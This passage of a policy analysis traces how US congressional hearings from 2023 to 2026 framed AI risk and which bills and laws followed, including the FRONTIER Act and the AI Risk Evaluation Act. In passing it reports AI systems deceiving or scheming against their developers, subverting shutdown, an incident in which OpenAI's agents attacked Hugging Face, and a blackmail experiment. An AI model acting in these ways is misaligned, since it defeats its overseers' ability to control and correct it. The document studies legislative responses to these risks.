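Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, proposed measures that someone worried about catastrophe would want. He asked for risk assessments before companies train very large models, controls built into chips to stop the development of large models without safeguards, and reports on training runs of more than 10^26 operations. President Biden's executive order used the same threshold four months later. But Matheny justified these measures mainly on grounds of competitiveness. He said a major accident or misuse could "dissolve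 our lead", much as nuclear accidents had set back nuclear power.

The two witnesses from business disagreed with larger companies. Shahin Farshchi of the venture capital firm Lux Capital warned that Google, Amazon and Microsoft were entrenching their dominance because AI startups needed their computing power, and compared the danger to Standard Oil. Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face was backed by Lux, argued that open science and open-source software would keep the country ahead. Dewey Murdick of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) set out three priorities in *Dewey Murdick's Testimony Before the House Science, Space and Technology Committee*: people who know when to trust AI, more skilled workers, and constant checks on whether policies work, especially when facing rivals like China.

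This had little in common with the Senate hearing a month later, where Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell discussed biological weapons and rogue AI. Yet each panel included exactly one head of an AI company.

### Do company witnesses keep catastrophe out?

The table does not support the idea that executives keep catastrophic risk out of hearings by being there, and it points weakly the other way. Under the narrow rule, five panels had no company witness, and catastrophic risk was prominent at only one of them, the insiders' hearing. It was prominent at three of the eight panels with a company witness, or four counting the May 2023 hearing. Thirteen hearings are too few for statistics, and the one company witness at the rogue-agents hearing, from an industrial security firm, was not the person who raised loss of control.

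Executives were among the witnesses who raised the risk of mass harm, including Amodei in July 2023 and Jack Clark before the House China committee. Even at Cruz's hearing, the most specific warning about it came from Microsoft's president.

A witness's framing could also change while their job stayed the same. Altman reversed his position on licensing between 2023 and 2025, which his role at OpenAI would not have predicted. Affiliation does help predict which remedies a witness will avoid. For example, neither Altman in 2023 nor the four executives in 2025 asked Congress to make it easier to sue their companies.

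The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that industry witnesses may help keep some risks from being discussed. Altman passed up chances to describe loss of control in May 2023, and at Cruz's hearing, where every witness was an executive, nobody on the panel had a reason to bring it up. That hearing fits Bachrach and Baratz's idea that power can include keeping an issue off the agenda, but Cruz, rather than the witnesses, had chosen the subject and the panel.

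### Chair, party, committee and date

The R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) explains the difference in framing by date. It contrasts Blumenthal's hearing of May 2023 with Cruz's of May 2025, describing the earlier debate as "far more fear-based" and the race with China as the dominant concern two years later. But the committee, the chair, the majority party and the president also changed between those two hearings. Most of these differences disappear when hearings within the House Science Committee are compared, and there the framing changed little. The committee's members and witnesses talked mainly about American leadership in June 2023, and its subcommittee did so again in April 2025. The shift that R Street saw in the Senate owes a lot to which committee was taking the lead.

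Party affiliation explains witness lists less well than it explains members' questions. Cruz and Hawley, both Republicans, held hearings four months apart. Cruz called four executives, who testified about the AI race, while Hawley called parents and experts, who testified about children who had died.

The committee holding a hearing matters more to its framing than whether industry witnesses dominate. On January 14, 2026, three House committees held AI hearings. Education and Workforce discussed an "AI-ready America", Science assessed the White House's AI plan, and Foreign Affairs took up "Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party". Theories of jurisdiction predict roughly this pattern, but jurisdiction still leaves a chair a lot of room to choose topics. The House Energy and Commerce subcommittee that questioned psychiatrists about chatbots in November 2025 turned to engineered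 pathogens a month later.

The chair's announced subject is the best guide to the framing in nearly every case. This is partly circular, since the chair writes the title and chooses most of the witnesses for the same reasons. Hearings where the chair and industry differ are more informative. At Cruz's hearing, every executive except Altman supported federal AI standards, while Cruz called standards a "code word for regulation", according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP. The strongest opposition to government standards at that hearing came from the chair rather than the companies.

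Events can temporarily override all of this. Hawley's hearing on rogue agents depended on a break-in outside his control, and his preferences showed mainly in his focus on liability.

### The opposite charge

In the fall of 2023, the loudest complaint about influence was that people focused on catastrophic risk had too much of it. Politico's October article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy had helped create in 2022. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the institute's first fellows.

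The placements were well chosen if the aim was influence. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, Chuck Schumer's three partners in the AI forums, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Blumenthal had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI, and other fellows had worked for the House Science and Senate Commerce committees. Open Philanthropy had also given RAND more than $15 million that spring and CSET $97 million since 2019.

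Critics made two arguments from this, one about lawmakers' attention and one about money. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher who had attended Schumer's first forum, said that a focus on existential danger would lead to unsuitable policies and steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist, said that Congress has a short attention span for technology and might legislate only once. The second argument concerned ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz had invested in the company, and an Open Philanthropy officer sat on its board. In September 2023, three months after he testified, Matheny joined a trust that helps oversee it. Raji argued that licensing, which several people in the network favored, would entrench the companies already able to comply.

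The organisations rejected both arguments. Remco Zwetsloot, who ran Horizon, said it did not screen fellows for belief in long-term risks or direct them to particular offices. According to a 2022 document that Politico found, the program would consider candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks, but it also valued ideological diversity. RAND and CSET said funders did not control their conclusions. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy argued that rules for frontier models would burden the richest companies and spare smaller ones. Horizon and Open Philanthropy also pointed to other groups that pay for congressional fellows, and Zwetsloot said he would prefer Congress to hire its own experts.

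Fortune (2023) went further than Politico and described the influence as covert, which was only partly fair because Horizon listed many of the placements on its own website. But Politico also reported that on April 19, 2023, Jeff Alstott of RAND emailed contacts a detailed, confidential plan for licensing advanced AI. Alstott said he had shared the plan with about 40 congressional staff members of both parties, and RAND said he had asked for confidentiality because it was not final. Four weeks after the email, Altman proposed licensing to Blumenthal's subcommittee. Some of the staff in the room may already have read a version of the idea, so Altman probably deserves less credit for introducing it to Congress than the transcript suggests.

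The network clearly supplied some witnesses, but it is harder to establish whether it changed what members heard. Alstott testified about existential risks to a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee in September 2023, alongside Murdick, and Mitt Romney said such testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Of the 50 witnesses in the table, though, only Matheny, Murdick and Helen Toner worked for institutes that the article names as recipients. Two of those three appeared at the House Science hearing, where competitiveness prevailed. A spokesperson for that committee said its fellow worked on priorities including innovation and American competitiveness. The three senators with fellows later published a roadmap whose chapter on risk did not mention extinction.

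The strongest evidence of influence comes from outside the hearings. In October 2023, Matheny told RAND staff that its analyses had "informed" new export controls and a forthcoming White House action, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The charge that licensing would serve the big companies has become less convincing. Clark opposed licensing as early as June 2023, saying that it "looks like picking winners", and by 2025 Altman and Microsoft's Brad Smith were warning against requiring government approval before release.

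Companies had much greater means of influence than a dozen fellows. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counts 3,570 people who lobbied on AI at least once in 2025, up from 1,332 in 2022. They made up 26 per cent of all federal lobbyists in 2025, though not all of them worked for technology companies and many probably spent little time on AI. But lobbying happens in private meetings, so counting witnesses will understate the influence of anyone who can get a meeting.

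### Does one fear crowd out another?

Raji and Venkatasubramanian assumed that attention to catastrophe reduces attention to present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people in three survey experiments in 2024, two in the United States and one in both the United States and Britain. Each participant read either no headlines or five news headlines about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. They then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

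Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In one experiment, people who had read the headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result that was borderline significant after correction for the number of tests. The effect did not recur in the next, larger experiment. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

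Hoes and Gilardi studied the public, not legislators. A person can worry about two things at once, but a senator with five minutes cannot ask about both at length, and a committee can hold only so many hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether institutions shift their agendas, money and expertise.

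In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) break the distraction argument into steps and find little support for the causal ones. Critics say, for example, that talk of extinction drives investment in AI. Swoboda and colleagues think it more likely that ChatGPT increased investment, which then increased worry about extinction. They also point out that more money could pay for work on both kinds of risk. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk, but readers can check the reasoning for themselves.

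The clearest case in Congress of one framing displacing another is Cruz's hearing, where discussion of the AI race crowded out loss of control. Talk of extinction is a poor explanation for why senators heard so little about discrimination. The witnesses at the hearings on journalism, deepfakes and chatbots had not come to testify about biased algorithms either, and extinction was not taking up the time there.

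## What reached the text of bills

Senators can hear a warning and do nothing about it, and a hearing may not have influenced a bill on the same subject. Ideas for bills also come from committee staff, lobbyists, companies, state legislators, presidents and AI incidents. This makes the effect of testimony hard to isolate, but a few checks can rule it out or make it more plausible.

### Checking whether testimony shaped a bill

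Comparing dates is the most useful check on whether testimony influenced a bill, because it can rule influence out. If sponsors announced a proposal before a witness spoke, the witness can at most have changed its details. The relevant date is when the sponsors settled on the idea, which may be long before they introduced the bill. News coverage can obscure that date. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, linked the House kill switch bill to the July break-in, although its sponsors had a draft before the attack became public.

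If the hearing came first, it helps to find out who raised the idea and whether the bill's sponsors heard it. In July 2023, Stuart Russell asked a Senate Judiciary subcommittee to require a kill switch in any system that breaks into other computers or copies itself. In September 2026, Senator John Kennedy, who had questioned witnesses at the same subcommittee's May 2023 hearing, was preparing his own kill switch bill, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). Russell is a possible source, but three years had passed since his testimony. More likely sources are the similar bill that two House members had introduced in July and the OpenAI incident, which had given many people a reason to want such a bill.

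Shared wording is weaker evidence than it seems, partly because the same words can describe different dangers. In June 2026, Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, submitted an amendment to the House Rules Committee that listed "loss of operational control over critical infrastructure" among AI security risks. A keyword search would match this phrase with Russell's testimony, but here the people losing control are the operators of, say, a power grid, and the AI might be doing exactly what an attacker told it to do.

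A bill and a witness's testimony can also match because they share a source. The computing threshold in Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's 2025 testing bill is the same as the one in Jason Matheny's House testimony and in President Biden's executive order. Matheny's institute, RAND, was advising both Congress and the White House. The senators could have taken the number from any of these sources.

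The clearest copying in these bills is from a state law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a "critical safety incident" with a list of four items: tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and a model's use of "deceptive techniques" against its developer. California's frontier AI law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, lists the same four items in the same order and mostly the same words. The House text drops California's condition that a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Someone who compared the bill only with hearing transcripts might have credited Jack Clark's account of the blackmail experiment instead.

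Lobbyists and companies can also send wording straight to lawmakers. Two weeks before Hawley's hearing on rogue agents, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders about "loss-of-control incidents", asking for binding federal standards, mandatory independent audits and respect for state laws. One signatory, Common Sense Media, had supplied a witness for Hawley's chatbot hearing a year earlier, so the same organisation can influence a bill through both hearings and direct contact with lawmakers. In October 2026, Anthropic was circulating a complete draft bill, which Hashim (2026) judged much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

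Senators had their own drafts before the rogue-agents hearing. By mid-September, negotiators were working on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026), the release approvals in Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would in effect formalize what the Trump administration was already doing. The White House's SI Force had also told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31.

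### Following "loss of control" through the bills

A risk can appear in three parts of a bill. Findings explain why Congress is acting and impose no duties. Definitions set the meaning of terms but matter only if another clause uses them. Operative clauses create duties, powers and penalties.

In April 2023, before Sam Altman first testified to Congress, Edward Markey, Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck introduced a bill to deny federal money to any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without "meaningful human control". They feared that commanders would hand the launch decision to a machine. Biden's October 2023 executive order came closer to the later meaning of loss of control, in which a machine takes control itself. It described the models of greatest concern partly by their potential to evade human oversight through deception.

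Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), defines a "loss-of-control scenario" in seven alternative ways. Some match what Russell and Yoshua Bengio described to the two senators, such as a system that subverts attempts to shut it down or pursues goals its designers did not intend. Others are far broader, such as a system that "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators", which could cover a customer-service chatbot that offers an unauthorised refund.

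The definition has legal consequences because later clauses rely on it:

1. A loss-of-control scenario counts as an "adverse AI incident". So does "scheming behavior", meaning that a system deceives its designers or operators.
2. The Energy Department would test advanced systems to learn how likely such incidents are.
3. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data or model weights on request.
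4. Nobody could release an advanced system without meeting these duties, on pain of heavy daily fines.

However, the bill sets no standard that a model must meet, so a developer would comply by taking part. A company could learn from the government that its model schemes against its operators and release it anyway. The ban also covers only release outside the company, so it would not have stopped an internal test like the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

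Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, has a smaller role in the bill. The definition of superintelligence includes a capacity to modify itself in ways that could escape human control, and the department would have to report on models' "automated AI development capabilities". The department would also propose ways to manage superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, including "potential nationalization". These provisions call for study and advice and do not limit what a company may build.

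According to Hashim and colleagues, the first bill to deal directly with self-improvement is the SAFE AI Act, which Beyer, Sara Jacobs and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy published as a discussion draft in the week of December 4, 2026. The draft would let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation impose "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or limits on what companies put into developing models. The center could also require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

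Daniel Kokotajlo could have influenced the draft, since his proposal to cut computing power for AI research came two months earlier and fits the draft's limits on inputs. But he testified in the Senate, and the draft's sponsors sit in the House. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also called on the industry to slow down that September. Beyer's interest in human control goes back at least to the 2023 nuclear bill.

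The table separates texts that only mention catastrophic risk from those that attach a consequence to it.

| Text | Where the risk appears | What follows from it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Definitions and testing clauses | Developers must submit to tests but need not pass them |
| Data center moratorium draft, March 2026 | Findings | No duty tied to the risk itself; data center construction stops |
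| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | Conditions for an emergency order | The government may order a shutdown |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Definition of a critical safety incident | Loss of control counts as an incident without proof of injury |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Definition of the forbidden system | A ban with prison terms |
| SAFE AI Act draft, December 2026 | Operative clauses | Limits on growth in capabilities, and required human oversight |

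### What the datasets count

AGORA is an archive of AI laws, bills and other policy documents run by the Emerging Technology Observatory, part of Georgetown's CSET. *Introducing AGORA* (Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, 2024) describes how its staff screen documents and tag them by risk, harm and strategy. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) uses 684 federal documents from AGORA, dated from January 2020 to January 20, 2026. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had scored each document on 24 risks. A document got the top score for a risk only if it set out specific measures against that risk, and a brief mention got a lower score.

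The table gives the risks closest to the three framings. The grouping is approximate, and one document can count under several risks.

| Group | Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with specific measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term harm | Loss of privacy | 184 (27%) | 48 |
| | Fraud, scams and manipulation | 160 (23%) | 62 |
| | Discrimination | 87 (13%) | 37 |
| | Environmental harm | 38 (6%) | 2 |
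| | Inequality and worse jobs | 36 (5%) | 7 |
| Catastrophic risk | Dangerous capabilities | 123 (18%) | 40 |
| | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 (16%) | 48 |
| | AI pursuing its own goals | 38 (6%) | 10 |
| Competition | Competitive dynamics | 251 (37%) | 41 |

Federal documents covered misuse of AI about as often as some present harms. They covered loss of control much less often, and only ten of the 684 documents had specific measures for it. Nine documents mentioned risks from groups of AI agents, and one of those had specific measures. The dataset ends six months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face together.

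The competition row is a poor measure of the competitiveness framing. Hung and colleagues define competitive dynamics as racing that makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems, while Ted Cruz and others feared that the country would race too slowly. The row's high count may include documents that merely mention rivalry with China. If so, it mixes two opposite arguments and can't show how often the competitiveness framing appears.

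The other figures need caution too. The 684 documents include executive orders and sections of larger laws as well as bills, and a minor clause counts as much as a major act. MIT, whose researchers ran the scoring project, warns that the model tended to find coverage where there was little. In the appendix by Hung and colleagues, the descriptions of fraud and weapons appear under each other's names. If the model worked from those descriptions, the two rows should be swapped. A low count doesn't mean that people lack protection, because the archive leaves out general laws that apply to AI without naming it, such as those against discrimination.

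Hung and colleagues' totals combine six years of documents, so they can't show how the mix changed. A newer list suggests loss of control was still uncommon in early 2026. Of the 12 bills at the top of American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker*, most from 2026, the think tank classed six as mitigating harms. Two of those concern children's use of chatbots, two copyright, one layoffs and one telecommunications security. The other six deal with the workforce or research.

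Among the bills linked to the hearings, Hawley and Blumenthal's was the only one introduced by the end of 2025 that tied duties to loss of control. At least four proposals did so between July and December 2026: Lieu's, the FRONTIER Act, the superintelligence ban and the SAFE AI Act draft. Kennedy's bill may be a fifth. These are prominent bills, not a random sample, but the shift is large. The OpenAI incident explains its timing better than any single hearing does.

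### What became law

The mix of AI provisions that Congress enacts is quite different from the mix that members introduce, because one member can introduce a bill but enacting it takes both chambers and usually the president. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* counts 147 AI provisions enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. All but 36 were parts of the annual defense authorisation acts, which set Pentagon policy and which members regard as must-pass. Even the National AI Initiative Act, the main federal law on AI research, passed as part of the defense act for fiscal 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*.

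Most of these provisions commission studies, fund research, bring agencies together or call for further policies. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory, very few place concrete requirements on AI systems. About twice as many address properties such as security and reliability as address harms to people. The defense act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, added 37 more AI sections.

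Concerns about catastrophe reached these laws in a mild form. One provision calls for a review of ways to protect against biological attacks that use AI. The 2023 proposal on nuclear launches would have cut off funding, while the defense act for fiscal 2025 states a policy that AI should not compromise the principle of human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. In the act for fiscal 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence. These provisions direct the government's own conduct and place no requirements on AI companies.

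The main exception is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025. The act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images faked with AI, and requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced the bill in June 2024, prompted partly by the case of Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager whose classmate had made fake nude pictures of her. Berry testified later that month at a field hearing that Cruz held in Dallas.

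Nearly every state already had a law against sharing real intimate images without consent before Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Meta and other large platforms supported the bill, and Melania Trump campaigned for it. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent and the House by 409 votes to 2. Some digital rights groups warned that people could use its rule requiring platforms to remove reported images within 48 hours to take down lawful material, but they persuaded few members.

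### Framing or narrowness

The table sets the cases beside the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

| Hearing or meeting | Dominant framing | Linked proposal | Which came first | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Judiciary, July 2023 | Catastrophic risk | AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hearing, by 26 months | Introduced; sponsors sought a vote in September |
| Senate forums, fall 2023 | Mixed | Roadmap of May 2024 | Forums, though the spending target dated from 2021 | Not a bill |
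| Senate Commerce, Dallas, June 2024 | Near-term harm | TAKE IT DOWN Act | Bill, by days | Law |
| Senate Judiciary, September 2024 | Catastrophic risk, near-term harm | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Hearing, but the idea was older | Introduced |
| Senate Commerce, May 2025 | Competitiveness | Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | Idea before the hearing, text days after | Removed by the Senate, 99–1 |
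| House China committee, June 2025 | Competitiveness, catastrophic risk | No Adversarial AI Act | Same day; a sponsor described it before the testimony | Introduced |
| Senate Judiciary, September 2025 | Near-term harm | GUARD Act | Hearing, by 42 days | Approved by committee, 22–0 |
| Sanders briefing, September 2026 | Catastrophic risk | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Proposal, by 13 days | Introduced |
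| Senate Homeland Security, September 2026 | Catastrophic risk | AI Agent Accountability Act | Proposal, by a day | Introduced |
| Same hearing | Catastrophic risk | SAFE AI Act draft | Hearing, by two months | Discussion draft |

The GUARD Act passes the most checks on dates, sponsors and content. Even for that bill, the testimony probably did more to apply existing ideas to chatbots than to suggest new ones. For most of the other bills, either the central idea came before the testimony, or so much else happened between the hearing and the bill that the hearing's influence is impossible to estimate.

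Framing is a poor guide to what becomes law. The TAKE IT DOWN Act became law, but the Kids Online Safety Act, which shares its near-term-harm framing, still has not. The competitiveness framing has done well in defense acts but badly when it came with preemption. After the Senate rejected the moratorium, supporters also failed to get a similar policy into the defense bill, and Trump then issued an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, according to an *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025). Attaching a disputed measure to a must-pass bill is therefore not always enough to get it enacted.

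Narrowness better fits the record of which bills passed. The TAKE IT DOWN Act deals with one kind of content and gives platforms one main task. The enacted measures that Hung and colleagues cite include training for federal purchasing staff and a research fellowship at the National Weather Service. Even these took 445 and 664 days to pass, respectively. Narrow bills often stall, too. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (June 2026) lists a bill on scam advertisements and another to help copyright owners find out whether AI companies used their work, neither of which had got past introduction.

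Prior consensus seems to separate the narrow bills that pass from those that don't. For fake intimate images, the states had settled the principle, the companies accepted the duty, and the White House was in favor. A House committee approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Committee approval is evidence of agreement among perhaps 50 members, and party leaders still decide what gets a vote. But consensus is easiest to see after a bill has passed, and one law that binds companies is very little evidence for a general rule.

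Loss of control has neither advantage so far, because a remedy such as testing or limiting every frontier model is broad and Congress has few earlier laws to build on. In mid-September 2026, Trump still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. Members who disliked regulation could point to the voluntary accord that AI executives signed at the White House as an alternative.

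In December, bills on subjects from copyright to kill switches were still in committee, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Any that are not law when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control the next Congress, and the committee chairs they choose will decide which of these bills get a hearing.
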